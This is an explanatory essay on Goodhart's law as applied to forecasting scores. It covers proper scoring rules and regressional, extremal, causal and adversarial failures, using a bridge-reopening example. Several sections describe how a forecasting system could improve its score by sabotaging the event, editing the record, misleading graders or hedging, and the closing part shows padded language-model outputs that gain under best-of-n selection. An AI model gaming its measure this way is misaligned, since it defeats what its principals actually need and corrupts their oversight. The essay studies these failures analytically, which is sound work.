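# Goodhart's law and forecasting accuracy as a target: how a system can raise its score by manipulating events, records and people

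## What a forecasting score measures and how it can be raised

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become less useful once people use it as a target. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who was thinking about the money supply, but it applies equally to exam results, crime figures and forecasting accuracy. People score forecasts because they want to know what will happen, and a good score is usually a sign that the forecaster knows. But a forecaster can also get a good score in ways that teach other people nothing or leave them worse off.

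Suppose a haulage company depends on a bridge that has closed for repairs. The company pays a forecaster to state the probability that the bridge will reopen by 1 June, and pays her more if her forecast is more accurate. The company is the *principal*, the one who asks for the forecast and acts on it. Its *goal* is to know whether to plan June's deliveries over the bridge or around it. Because the company cannot observe what the forecaster knows, it bases her pay on a score calculated from her stated probability and the outcome. This score is the *proxy*, the measurable quantity that she optimises in place of the goal.

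Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, write the relation between a proxy M and a goal G as M = G + ξ, where ξ is the discrepancy between them. While nobody is trying to raise ξ, a high M is decent evidence of a high G. That evidence becomes less reliable when someone selects hard for M, because raising ξ also raises M. *Optimisation pressure* is how strongly outputs or actions are selected for a high value of the proxy. If that pressure breaks the statistical relation between proxy and goal, the result is a *Goodhart effect*.

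### Where the adage comes from

In the early 1970s central banks wanted to control inflation and needed a more manageable target. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart recalls that they chose monetary aggregates, which are variously defined totals of the money in an economy. Each country picked the aggregate that had so far kept the steadiest relationship with incomes, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and the property boom and bust would explain some of this, but Goodhart was struck that the breakdown seemed most extreme in the aggregates that the banks had chosen as targets.

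At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that a regularity in the data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He meant this as a throwaway line, and says it rested on limited observation without deeper analysis. In a note on the law's wording, McIntyre (2000) repeats an explanation from the British reference book *Pears Cyclopaedia*, which is that financial institutions can easily devise new types of asset. If the authorities restrain one kind of deposit, banks can offer a similar one that falls outside the definition.

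Goodhart compares his law with the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's argument that people change their behaviour when policy changes, so relationships estimated under the old policy stop holding. He thinks his own version is a bit more general because the authorities also have incentives. Once they have set a target, they want to show that they have met it, so they may change their own conduct or overlook manipulation they see by the regulated firms. The same could happen with forecasts, since whoever checks the score may also want it to be good.

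The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached much the same conclusion from the evaluation of social programmes. His paper *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) contains what people now call Campbell's law. The more officials use a number to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it and the more it distorts the social process it was meant to monitor. The article *Campbell’s Law* repeats his example of a police force whose performance measure is the proportion of crimes solved. Officers can corrupt the figure by leaving complaints unrecorded until they have solved them. The measure also distorts policing itself if officers press suspects to confess to crimes they did not commit in exchange for a plea bargain.

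Campbell's law predates Goodhart's, though sources differ slightly on how certain this is. Campbell presented a version of his paper in Visegrád, Hungary, in May 1974, the year before Goodhart presented his in Sydney. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, which sorts the failures into four variants, say only that Campbell's law "arguably" has precedence. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, says more firmly that Campbell came first and that the two reached the idea independently. Some people date Campbell's idea to 1969, and Campbell (1969), in *Reforms as experiments*, observed that most administrators prefer evaluations whose outcomes they can control. That remark is about which evaluations officials will allow, and it does not state the later law.

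The best-known wording of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. In *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper about the auditing of British universities, she wrote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She was adapting a similar line that Keith Hoskin had published the year before. One of her examples was the upper second, a good but common class of British degree. The more everyone expects students to get one, the less you can infer about a student who has one. Her sentence is catchier than Goodhart's and also stronger, because it drops his "tend to". It is probably too strong, since Majka and El-Mhamdi define a case, which they call "no Goodhart", in which the proxy stays informative under optimisation and the goal still reaches its maximum.

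### Brier loss and honest reporting

The usual score for a probability forecast comes from meteorology. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wrote from the US Weather Bureau, after what he described as more than half a century of controversy over how to verify weather forecasts. One of the main difficulties, he thought, was getting people to agree on a scale of goodness. For a yes-or-no event, *Brier loss* is the squared difference between the stated probability q and the outcome y:

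loss = (q − y)²

Here y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster's record is her average score over many questions. A forecaster who answers 0.5 to every question scores 0.25 on each, which is a benchmark for having no knowledge of the outcomes.

Say the forecaster believes that the bridge has a 0.7 chance of reopening by 1 June. If she reports 0.7, she loses 0.09 if it reopens and 0.49 if it stays shut, so her expected loss is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she exaggerates her confidence and reports 0.9, she loses 0.01 if it reopens and 0.81 if it stays shut, so her expected loss rises to 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, the same as if she had reported 0.5. She expects the exaggerated report to score better than the honest one seven times out of ten, but its average loss is higher because it loses so much more when the bridge stays shut.

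This holds for any belief. If the probability of the event is p and the forecaster reports q, her expected loss is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

Her report appears only in the first term on the right, which is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. So the best she can do is say what she believes. A scoring rule is *proper* if stating one's true belief gives the best expected score, and *strictly proper* if every other report does worse. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, give the same definition in terms of payouts, where higher is better, so they put a minus sign in front of the square.

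Many reasonable-looking scores are not proper. Suppose the company used the distance between q and y without squaring it. If the forecaster believed the bridge had a 0.7 chance of reopening, reporting 0.7 would give her an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, while reporting 1 would give her an expected penalty of only 0.3. The company would be rewarding her for claiming certainty whenever she leaned one way.

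But the argument for honesty treats p as fixed. Boeken and colleagues point out that most work on scoring rules assumes that the forecast does not affect the event. They find this assumption stated explicitly in a 1956 paper by McCarthy, who also assumes that the principal does not influence the event. The assumption is fine for a forecast of tomorrow's rain, but it fails for a *performative prediction*, one that changes the probability of the event it is about, such as a warning of heavy traffic that sends drivers another way. It also fails for a forecaster who can tamper with the bridge.

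### Why predictable events score better

When the forecaster reports her true belief, the first term is zero and her expected loss is p(1 − p). The slope of this loss is 1 − 2p, so it rises from zero at p = 0 to a maximum at p = 0.5, then falls back to zero at p = 1.

| Probability of the event | Expected Brier loss of an honest forecast |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 or 0.3 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 or 0.1 | 0.09 |
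| 0.95 or 0.05 | 0.0475 |
| 0.99 or 0.01 | 0.0099 |
| 1 or 0 | 0 |

A score therefore improves when the world becomes more predictable, whichever outcome becomes more likely. The forecaster does equally well if a bridge is almost certain to reopen or almost certain to stay shut, even though these outcomes are not equally good for the company.

Switching to another proper rule would not remove this effect. For any fixed report, the expected loss is a straight line in p, because it is an average of two possible losses with weights p and 1 − p. At each p, the honest forecaster's expected loss is on the lowest of these lines, and the lower edge they form can only bend downwards. So if a strictly proper rule gives zero loss for a correct claim of certainty, the honest forecaster's expected loss is zero at both ends and positive in between. Under the logarithmic score, another common proper rule,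 the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened. An honest forecaster's expected loss is then about 0.69 at p = 0.5, 0.61 at 0.7 and 0.20 at 0.95.

A forecaster can innocently bring p(1 − p) down by finding things out. Suppose an engineer is about to inspect the bridge. Half of such inspections go well, in which case the chance of reopening is 0.9, and half go badly, in which case it is 0.5. If the forecaster answers before reading the report, she should say 0.7 and expect to lose 0.21. If she reads it first, she expects to lose 0.09 half the time and 0.25 the other half, an average of 0.17. She scores better because the report lets her tell the likely cases from the doubtful ones, without changing anything about the bridge.

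People who evaluate forecasts call the 0.21 the *uncertainty* of the events and the 0.04 that she gained by reading the report her *resolution*. A third term, zero here, penalises probabilities that don't match how often things happen. The average loss is uncertainty minus resolution plus that penalty. This breakdown treats the uncertainty as a property of the questions that the forecaster can't change, as McCarthy assumed. If she can make the events more certain, the loss falls just as it does when she learns something, and the average loss alone does not show which of the two happened.

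### Four routes to a lower loss

A forecaster who chooses her own questions can improve her score by picking easy ones, so suppose the company sets the questions. She can then lower her loss in four ways: learn more, change the event, change the record that settles it, or mislead the people who make decisions or grade her forecasts. Only learning more serves the company's goal.

Learning more is slow because she has to read inspection reports, talk to the contractor, and find out how often repairs like this one overrun. It also has a limit, because some of what decides the reopening date may be unknowable in April. As she approaches that limit, each further improvement takes more work, and the other three ways to raise her score become more attractive by comparison.

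Changing the event has no such ceiling. It is also usually easier to keep a bridge shut than to get it open, and the score doesn't care which. Suppose the forecaster damages a bearing, and the chance of reopening falls from 0.7 to 0.02. She reports 0.02, quite honestly, and her expected loss drops from 0.21 to about 0.02. Scoring her against rivals would make things worse: a rival who knows nothing of the damage still says 0.7 and now expects to lose about 0.48, so the saboteur looks brilliant. One could object that the company did get what it paid for, since she told it that the bridge would stay shut and the bridge stayed shut. But the company wanted to know the date so that it could use the bridge, and she has taken that away. (Had she chased up a late permit and got the bridge open early, everyone would have been pleased, but nothing in the score would have steered her towards the permit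 rather than the bearing.)

A system can also raise its score by changing the record without touching the bridge. If the contract settles the question by the city's road-closures page, then y is whatever that page shows on 1 June, and someone with access to the page can set it. The police in Campbell's example changed the record when they held back complaints. Campbell also compared voting in Chicago, where elaborate precautions protected the count, with the census, which had few precautions, and people could easily evade those. Most records that settle forecasting questions are probably protected more like the census than the vote. Whoever set up a road-closures page did it for drivers and had no reason to guard it against someone who had bet on one of its entries.

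A forecaster can raise her score by misleading the people whose choices shape the event, or by misleading the grader. If she convinces the city's engineers that a sound bearing is cracked, they will keep the bridge closed in good faith, and she never has to touch it. The *grader* is whatever settles how an answer scores, which could be a person, a record or a program. Suppose that on 1 June one lane is open, to cars only, and a clerk at the haulage company has to rule on whether the bridge has "reopened". A forecaster who gave reopening a probability of 0.95 loses 0.0025 if he rules yes and 0.9025 if he rules no, so she has a strong incentive to write him a persuasive memo, even though the company's lorries still can't cross. If the clerk hired her, he may also be easier to persuade.

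## Four ways a measure fails once it is optimised

A forecasting score can stop reflecting what the company wants to know because of luck, unusual conditions, the company's own interventions, or manipulation by others. Manheim and Garrabrant call these mechanisms *regressional*, *extremal*, *causal* and *adversarial* Goodhart. *New paper*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of their work, illustrates all four with height as a proxy for basketball skill. Height helps, but the best player is only 6 feet 3 inches, and a random seven-footer would probably be worse (regressional). The tallest man on record, Robert Wadlow, was 8 feet 11 inches and needed leg braces to walk (extremal). Someone who notices the correlation might take up basketball to grow taller, which would not work (causal). A player who wants a team to pick him may lie about his height (adversarial).

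In the regressional and extremal variants, the principal only selects. It accepts any case in which the proxy M reaches some threshold c, and a higher c means more optimisation pressure. In the causal variant, the principal also changes something in the world. The adversarial variant needs another agent with its own goals. A high M is good in these models, whereas a low Brier loss is good in forecasting, so M here can be 0.25 minus a forecaster's average loss, where 0.25 is the loss from always answering 0.5.

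### Regressional: selecting for luck

In the simplest model, the proxy M is the goal G plus random noise: M = G + normal(μ, σ²). Selecting for a high M therefore also selects for high noise.

Suppose 1,000 forecasters answer a season of questions, and each one's score is her skill plus her luck. Skill and luck are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 3.24, so the top score averages about 1.41 × 3.24 = 4.6. Skill and luck contribute equally to the spread of scores, so on average the winner's 4.6 is about 2.3 skill and 2.3 luck. The winner is usually not the most skilled forecaster, whose skill averages about 3.24.

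Luck was as likely to lower any single score as to raise it, so the error came from picking the top one. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the general case, in which an analyst makes unbiased estimates of several options, picks the one with the highest estimate, and is disappointed on average. In the paper's Bayesian remedy, the analyst starts with a belief about how the true values are spread and adjusts each estimate towards it. Here the corrected estimate of a forecaster's skill is half her measured score, so the company expects 2.3 from the winner, which is what it gets on average.

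Manheim and Garrabrant write that regressional Goodhart cannot be avoided. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, write that it seems the easiest form to beat: "just use Bayes". The two claims are compatible because halving every score corrects the estimate but leaves the ranking alone. The company still hires the same woman and misses the one with a skill of 3.24, and the winner's raw score still overstates her skill by 2.3. To choose better, the company needs a better measure. Averaging four seasons would halve the standard deviation of luck and raise the winner's expected skill to about 2.9.

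Bayesian correction can also improve the choice itself when some scores are noisier than others. *Goodhart's Curse*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopaedia of AI alignment, gives the example of an agent choosing among ten actions. Five are worth $10 each, which the agent can estimate to within about $2, and five are worth −$20 each, which it can estimate only to within about $100. The highest estimate will belong to one of the bad actions roughly nine times in ten. Something similar happens on a leaderboard that mixes forecasters who have answered five questions with forecasters who have answered 500. The newcomers' averages vary much more, so they tend to fill the top and bottom places. Correction moves their scores further towards the mean, and somebody with a long record may then come first. Demski and Garrabrant give a more extreme case, in which the noise is always exactly +10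 or −10 while the true values vary by about 1. Anyone who knows this can nearly always tell which error a reading contains and remove it.

In a real tournament, chance also affects the scores of less accurate forecasters more. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated a contest with 100 questions, 300 contestants and squared error as the score. The typical error in a contestant's probabilities rose evenly from 0 for the most accurate contestant to 0.3 for the least accurate. The winner most often ranked around 100th in accuracy, and the most accurate contestants never won. The most accurate contestants give nearly the same answers, so they get nearly the same score. The answers of those around 100th in accuracy vary more, and there are enough of these contestants that a few happen to err towards what actually occurred.

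In a simpler version, every event has a probability of 0.5. A perfect forecaster answers 0.5 each time, and her total loss over 100 questions is exactly 25. Someone who answers 0.4 or 0.6 at random has an expected loss of 26, but has about a 15 per cent chance of beating her. With 300 contestants, Aldous would expect a winning total of around 23. A perfect forecaster can't score 23, so a company that knew the set-up could conclude from the winning score that the winner was not one of the best.

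The paradox weakens when nobody is very accurate. If typical errors range from 0.15 to 0.45, better contestants win more often than worse ones, though by less than most people would guess. The simulation also assumes that contestants err independently. Aldous thinks this is unrealistic because people who judge the same evidence tend to be wrong in the same direction.

All these corrections depend on knowing how much luck is involved. Demski and Garrabrant note that the exact calculation is often too large to carry out, and that its answer deserves trust only if the truth is among the possibilities it considers, a condition they call *realizability*. In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019), Demski withdrew his earlier claim that Bayes beats the regressional variant. A Bayesian whose starting beliefs are wrong can see one winner after another disappoint and still overestimate the next. Demski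 thinks it helps more if the estimates are calibrated, so that nobody can improve them by systematically shifting them up or down. A company can easily check this for forecasters by looking up how last year's winners did this year. The check is much weaker for a score better than any the company has seen before.

Whether any of this should be called Goodhart's law is disputed. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a reply to the blog post in which Garrabrant first proposed the four variants, argues that an imperfect measure doesn't get worse just because people optimise it. The example of the 1,000 forecasters supports this in one respect, since a measured score of 1 predicts a skill of 0.5 and a score of 4.6 predicts a skill of 2.3, which is half in both cases. But the correlation between score and skill falls from 0.71 in the whole field to about 0.38 among the top tenth of scorers, because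 their scores are closer together and luck explains more of the differences. The reply acknowledges this effect but doubts that Garrabrant had it in mind, and would keep the word "Goodhart" for failures beyond the error that everyone should have expected. That seems a reasonable use of the word, although many companies hire the top scorer without expecting that error.

### Extremal: leaving the range where the measure worked

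*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection pushes the proxy into a region where its old relation to the goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two ways this can happen.

In *model insufficiency*, the same relation holds everywhere, but the principal has learned a simplified version of it from a narrow range of cases. Their model is M = G(s) + G′(s), where s is the state of the world and G′ is the error from simplifying. A typical mistake is to fit a straight line to a curve that looked straight in the data.

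Suppose the haulage company lets forecasters answer at any time before 1 June, and its actual savings, in thousands of pounds, are 100M − 400M². Earlier forecasters managed values of M up to 0.02, where the squared term reduces savings only from 2 to 1.84, so the company doesn't notice it and concludes that savings are 100M. That formula predicts savings of 25 for a perfect record, which has an M of 0.25, but the actual savings are zero. Forecasters can get a perfect record by answering on the evening of 31 May, when anybody can see whether the barriers are still up and it is too late to reroute a lorry. Savings would be highest at an M of 0.125, where they reach 6.25.

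In a *change of regime*, the principal may have learned the relation correctly, but a different relation applies beyond some boundary a:

G = M + x if M ≤ a
G = M + y if M > a

One of Manheim and Garrabrant's examples is a wind gauge that may read too low at speeds above those it was designed for. Someone who had learned how measured wind relates to damage in ordinary weather would badly misjudge the damage from a hurricane.

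For the forecaster, the boundary could be the limit of what anyone can find out in April about a bridge due to reopen in June. Suppose nobody can honestly average a loss below 0.10 on such questions. Among forecasters who average between 0.10 and 0.25, a lower loss tends to mean more knowledge. A forecaster who keeps averaging 0.01 has probably done it some other way, perhaps by editing the road-closures page. The company can infer very little from her score about how well she reads an inspection report.

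Extremal failures are harder to anticipate than regressional ones because they may not appear under weak optimisation. A good enough set of prior beliefs would account for them too, but Demski and Garrabrant ask whether anyone should trust those beliefs to expose the faults in a proposal optimised to look good according to them. *AISC team report* (2023), by a group at the research programme AI Safety Camp, adds that the best actions usually lie outside the cases on which designers have much data. Designers therefore have to rely most on their assumptions in situations where they have little data to check them.

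### Causal: the principal breaks the link

So far the company has only chosen among forecasters and scores. *Causal* Goodhart arises when the company intervenes in a way that changes how the proxy relates to the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant stress that this can happen even if the principal understands the relation perfectly. For example, an operator with an excellent model of where the wind blows will still change the wind by building enough windmills in one place.

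They distinguish three places to intervene, starting with a *shared cause* of the proxy and the goal. Suppose diligence improves both a forecaster's score and her advice on matters that nobody scores. Let her score be diligence plus noise, and the quality of her advice be diligence plus independent noise, where diligence and the two noises each have a variance of 1. The correlation between score and advice is then 0.5. If the company makes all its forecasters equally diligent by requiring them to read every inspection report, only the noises still vary, and the correlation falls to zero. The company may well be better off, since its forecasters are working harder than before. But it can no longer use the scores to decide whose advice to take, and pushing harder for good scores would gain it nothing.

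The principal can also intervene on an *intermediary*, a link in the chain from the goal to the proxy. A forecaster's understanding of bridges affects the probability she submits, which affects her score. Suppose a manager who wants better figures for his department has everyone submit a betting market's odds. The scores may improve, but they no longer depend on what anyone in the department understands about bridges, so the company can't use them to find out whom to ask when a pier cracks.

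The crudest intervention is *metric manipulation*, in which the principal sets the proxy directly. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a teacher who changes students' grades. A manager could do the same with forecasts by voiding the worst misses after the event. If he voids only a few, the average score is still informative, but less so.

A principal that misunderstands the causes but only selects will run into the regressional or extremal variant instead. Suppose the company believes that scores reflect knowledge alone, while some forecasters have been covering easier bridges. Manheim and Garrabrant model this *ignored additional cause* as

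Metric ~ normal(X + Goal, σ²)

where X is the neglected cause, here how easy the bridges were. If X varies much as ordinary luck does, it simply adds to the noise. If it behaves differently from the noise that the company expected, selecting hard on the score can produce an extremal failure.

The same applies to an *ignored shared cause*, where Metric and Goal each equal X plus separate noise and the principal thinks one causes the other. The proxy works well while X varies but is useless among cases with the same X. An *ignored intermediary* only adds another source of error between the goal and the proxy.

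### Adversarial: somebody else optimises too

*Adversarial* Goodhart involves an agent whose goals differ from the principal's. Manheim and Garrabrant divide these cases by whether the principal gave the agent its motive.

In *adversarial misalignment* the agent already has a motive and takes advantage of the principal's measure. The case they name after Campbell's law has this model, with R for the regulator (their word for the principal) and A for the agent:

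M_R = G_R + X
M_A = G_A × X

Suppose the contractor repairing the bridge recommends forecasters to the company. The company wants skill (G_R) and hires by track record (M_R), which is skill plus luck (X). The contractor wants forecasters who will go easy on its delays, so its goal (G_A) is a forecaster's friendliness towards it. The contractor can't make the hiring decision, but it knows the company hires by track record, so it recommends forecasters whose friendliness times luck is high.

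The product of friendliness and luck is high for a friendly forecaster with a lucky record. It is also high for a hostile forecaster with an unlucky record, because two negative numbers multiply to a positive one, but the company will rarely hire someone with such a record. If luck averages zero, friendliness and the product are uncorrelated across all forecasters, but they are positively correlated among those whose records are good enough for the company to consider. By insisting on a good record, the company therefore does the contractor's sorting, without anyone falsifying a score or paying a bribe.

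The other adversarial cases are *cobra effects*, in which the principal creates the motive by offering an incentive. The name comes from a story, which Manheim and Garrabrant treat as possibly untrue, that the British authorities in India paid a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. Their model is

G_A,R = G_A,0 + M_R

The agent starts with goals G_A,0, and the principal adds its own metric to them, usually by paying the agent for it. In a *normal* cobra effect, the agent then finds and changes another cause of the metric, Y, which the principal had never observed or had assumed was constant.

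This is the position of a forecaster who is on performance pay and has access to the record. Before the company hired her, she had no interest in what the road-closures page displayed. By paying for accuracy, the company added its score to her goals. It had never counted the page, which is Y, as a separate cause of the score because it had always assumed that the page showed the true state of the bridge. When she sets the page to match her forecast, she carries out metric manipulation, as the manager did when he voided the misses, except that she works for the company and its pay scheme gave her a reason.

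An agent can also produce a normal cobra effect by changing a shared cause or an intermediary. For example, a forecaster who damages a bearing changes a shared cause, because the bearing's condition affects both the company's deliveries and how predictable the reopening is.

In a *non-causal* cobra effect, the agent has the same incentive but only selects which results to report. A forecaster might enter a tournament under twenty names, vary her answers a little under each, and show the company only the best record. If luck affected the twenty entries independently, the best score would on average be about 1.9 standard deviations above her expected score through luck alone.

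### Competing for first place

A prize for the best score can distort forecasts even when the scoring rule is proper and nobody manipulates the events or the records. Under a proper rule, a forecaster gets her best *expected score* by reporting what she believes. But if she wants to finish first, she cares about her chance of beating the others, and a different report may improve that chance.

MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, describes misreporting his own forecasts to protect a lead. In 2010, the mathematics department at York ran the first of its prediction tournaments for football championships, and he was ahead of his head of department with a few games to go. He then submitted more cautious probabilities than he had calculated. They turned out to be almost exactly the bookmakers' probabilities, which the head of department had been submitting all along. MacKay points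 out that players just behind the leader have the opposite temptation, to claim more certainty than they have and hope for luck. He would have everyone submit all their forecasts in advance. He adds that if an employer pays a forecaster by her Brier score, the bonus should be proportional to the score. A bonus for passing a threshold would bring the same temptations back.

Researchers had long known that contestants exaggerate in short forecasting competitions. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2025) proved that the problem need not fade as the number of questions grows, contrary to the usual view. The paper analysed the ordinary format, in which only the contestant with the best total score wins anything.

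When two contestants forecast a single event, both exaggerate. Suppose one knows that the event has a probability of 0.9 and the other knows nothing. In equilibrium, the informed contestant says the event is certain to happen, and her rival picks at random between saying it is certain and saying it is impossible. The informed contestant wins 70 per cent of the time.

The result about long competitions concerns a forecaster who knows every probability exactly, each being either 0.9 or 0.1, while her rivals know nothing and answer about 0.5. With 32 or more events, she does better by moving each report halfway to theirs, answering 0.7 when she believes 0.9 and 0.3 when she believes 0.1.

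Let f be the fraction of events in which the likelier outcome happens, and suppose her rivals always answer 0.5, which gives them a loss of 0.25. If she reports honestly, her average loss is 0.01f + 0.81(1 − f), which is below 0.25 when f is greater than 0.7. If she hedges, her average loss is 0.09f + 0.49(1 − f), which is below 0.25 when f is greater than 0.6. She therefore wins by hedging whenever she would win by reporting honestly, and also when f is between 0.6 and 0.7. Hedging raises her expected loss from 0.09 to 0.13, but that is still well below her rivals' 0.25.

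But she gains little by hedging. With 32 events, she fails to win about once in 1,200 times if she reports honestly, and less than once in 100,000 if she hedges. A habit of honesty, or a little concern for her average loss, could be enough to keep a real forecaster honest. The principal has more at stake. If it wants the probabilities themselves and the best forecaster in the field does hedge, it receives 0.7 for events that she knows to be 0.9 likely. Adding more questions doesn't remove her reason to hedge.

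Monroe and colleagues also found that two contestants are approximately truthful if each thinks the contest is fairly even and is sufficiently unsure about the other's reports and the outcomes. A small improvement in score then raises the chance of winning by about the same amount wherever it occurs, so maximising that chance is nearly the same as maximising the expected score. Because the scoring rule is proper, contestants do that by reporting truthfully. The more uncertain the difference in scores, the closer the reports come to the contestants' beliefs.

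Adding questions therefore makes the total score more uncertain, which helps discourage exaggeration, but it also widens the gap between a better forecaster and a worse one until the contest is no longer even. The theorem also covers only two people. With several strong contestants, each has to beat the best of the others, and Monroe and colleagues expect this to bring exaggeration back. They suggest that organisers reveal less on the leaderboard, so that no contestant knows she is far ahead or far behind.

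They also conjecture that, with enough questions, the ordinary format can still identify the best forecaster even if her reports are dishonest. That format may suit an organiser who only wants to know whom to hire.

### Where the categories blur

Manheim and Garrabrant say that the variants often occur together. The variants can also be hard to tell apart, as when a forecaster persuades a clerk to rule that the bridge has "reopened". She has changed an intermediary if the ruling comes between the event and the score, but she has manipulated the metric if the ruling is part of the score. Because she was on performance pay, it is a cobra effect in either case, and it is also an extremal failure if no honest forecaster had ever scored so well.

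Demski and Garrabrant have the same trouble classifying an agent that tampers with whatever its designers have made the authority on what is valuable. They consider calling it extremal, then causal, and leave open whether it is a fifth type. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (2026) raises a similar question about scored reports. It calculates how far the principal's own best decision rule shifts what the agent reports. The paper describes the result as causal Goodhart because the principal's rule causes the shift, but one could as easily class the agent's shading of her report as adversarial.

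*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the adversarial category is very broad and that it differs in kind from the others, because it refers to agents and their goals while the regressional and extremal variants are purely statistical. Manheim replied that every failure involving several agents is at bottom one of the single-agent failures, caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. On that view, "adversarial" describes why a measure failed and another label describes how. This fits the forecaster who edits the page, whose act is the same as the dishonest manager's.

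Manheim and Garrabrant concede that their categories do not match the original formulations, because nobody had laid out Goodhart's or Campbell's law formally. Majka and El-Mhamdi write that the taxonomy distinguishes the cases but does not fully formalise the problem. Its simple models show how a proxy can diverge from a goal, but they don't give a general rule for when it will or how badly.

Demski and Garrabrant expect the failures to appear in a rough order as optimisation gets stronger, with regressional failures first, then causal, extremal and finally adversarial ones. If they are right, a company that tries out its pay scheme on a few ordinary forecasters will find that luck explains some of the top scores, but will see little of the other failures. The trial would not show that the scheme is safe to use with a much more capable forecaster.

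## How much optimisation a flawed measure can bear

A company that knows its measure is flawed may still want to use it, while taking care not to optimise for it too strongly. This can work. Suppose the haulage company has a language model write briefings about the bridge and a program score them. Careful briefings make up 49 per cent of the model's output, have a true quality of 0.9 and score 0.62. Sloppy ones make up another 49 per cent, have a true quality of 0.6 and score 0.48. The other 2 per cent are padded with many impressive but irrelevant figures, and they have a true quality of 0.4 but score 0.64.

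The numbers, though not the briefings, come from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026). In that paper, the score is 60 per cent true quality and 40 per cent some other feature that the scorer happens to reward. The score is a good guide to true quality across the model's ordinary output, where the two have a correlation of 0.88.

Now suppose the company asks for n briefings and uses the one with the highest score. People call this *best-of-n*, and a larger n means more optimisation pressure. The company avoids a padded briefing only if none of the n is padded, which has a probability of 0.98ⁿ. It ends up with a sloppy one only if all n are sloppy, which has a probability of 0.49ⁿ. The expected true quality is therefore

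0.4 + 0.5 × 0.98ⁿ − 0.3 × 0.49ⁿ.

| Briefings to choose from | Expected score | Expected true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| 19 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.47 |

Gans gives the starting quality of 0.743 and shows that quality tends to 0.4 if training pushes the model hard enough towards high scores. The best-of-n figures are calculated here from his numbers and do not appear in his paper.

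True quality peaks at n = 4. From n = 19 onwards, the company would do better to use the first briefing it gets. It can't detect this from the score, because the expected score keeps rising. Moderate pressure helps here, but the company also needs to know whether other measures behave the same way, and how to find the peak when it can't see true quality.

### When more selection is useless and when it is harmful

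In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) model a measure M as the goal G plus a discrepancy ξ. They examine how M and G correlate among the cases in the top fraction α of M as α shrinks. Under their *weak* Goodhart's law, the correlation goes to about zero, so selecting for even higher M stops improving G. Under their *strong* law, the correlation becomes negative, so further selection lowers G.

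If the discrepancy is independent of the goal, its tail determines which of the two laws holds. The tail describes how quickly discrepancies become less likely as they get larger.

Suppose a goal is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the error has an exponential distribution with an average of 0.1. A case with goal g clears a threshold m above 1 only if its error is at least m − g. A case with a goal of 1 is therefore about 22,000 times as likely to clear the threshold as a case with a goal of 0, whatever the threshold. Raising the threshold doesn't change the mix of successful cases, so their expected goal stays at 0.90, as the weak law describes.

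If the error follows a power law, very large errors are rare, but much less rare than under an exponential. El-Mhamdi and Hoang plot an example in which the chance of an error above x falls in proportion to x^−2.5. At a threshold of 2, a case with a goal of 1 is 5.7 times as likely to get through as a case with a goal of 0. At a threshold of 10 it is 1.3 times as likely, and at 100 only 1.03 times. By then almost everything that gets through does so because of a huge error, and the expected goal has fallen back to 0.5, which is what the company would get by choosing at random. This fall is what the strong law describes. Harm here means doing worse than at the peak, since an independent error of this kind can't push the expected goal below its starting point.

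Normally distributed errors do much less harm. The correlation between the measure and the goal still falls to zero, but extremely slowly, and the goal's expected value keeps rising. The 1,000 forecasters whose scores were half skill and half luck are an example.

If the goal has a power-law tail too, the result depends on which tail is heavier. When the goal's tail is heavier, the cases with the highest scores really are exceptional, and the correlation goes to one. When the error's tail is heavier, selection eventually does harm, but it can take very strong selection for the harm to appear. In one case that El-Mhamdi and Hoang plot, it appears only when they select about the top one in four million, so a company that tested such a measure on a few thousand cases would see nothing wrong.

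They also offer a rough guide for heavy-tailed errors. With a correlation of 0.9 between measure and goal, keeping less than about the top half of cases can be counterproductive. Safely keeping only the top 1 per cent would require a correlation of 0.99995. The briefings have a correlation of 0.88, so under this guide the company would stop at about the best of two, even though the best of four is better. The guide is therefore too cautious for the briefings, and it would be far too strict for normally distributed errors.

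### When the error depends on the goal

The briefings did worse at n = 100 than at n = 1 because the program's scoring errors depended on the briefings' quality. It overrated only the padded briefings, which were also the worst. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that this kind of dependence can do unlimited damage. In their example, the error averages zero and has the same variance at every value of the goal, yet selecting harder drives the expected goal towards minus infinity. The error has its heaviest tail where the goal is worst, so the most extreme scores come from the worst cases.

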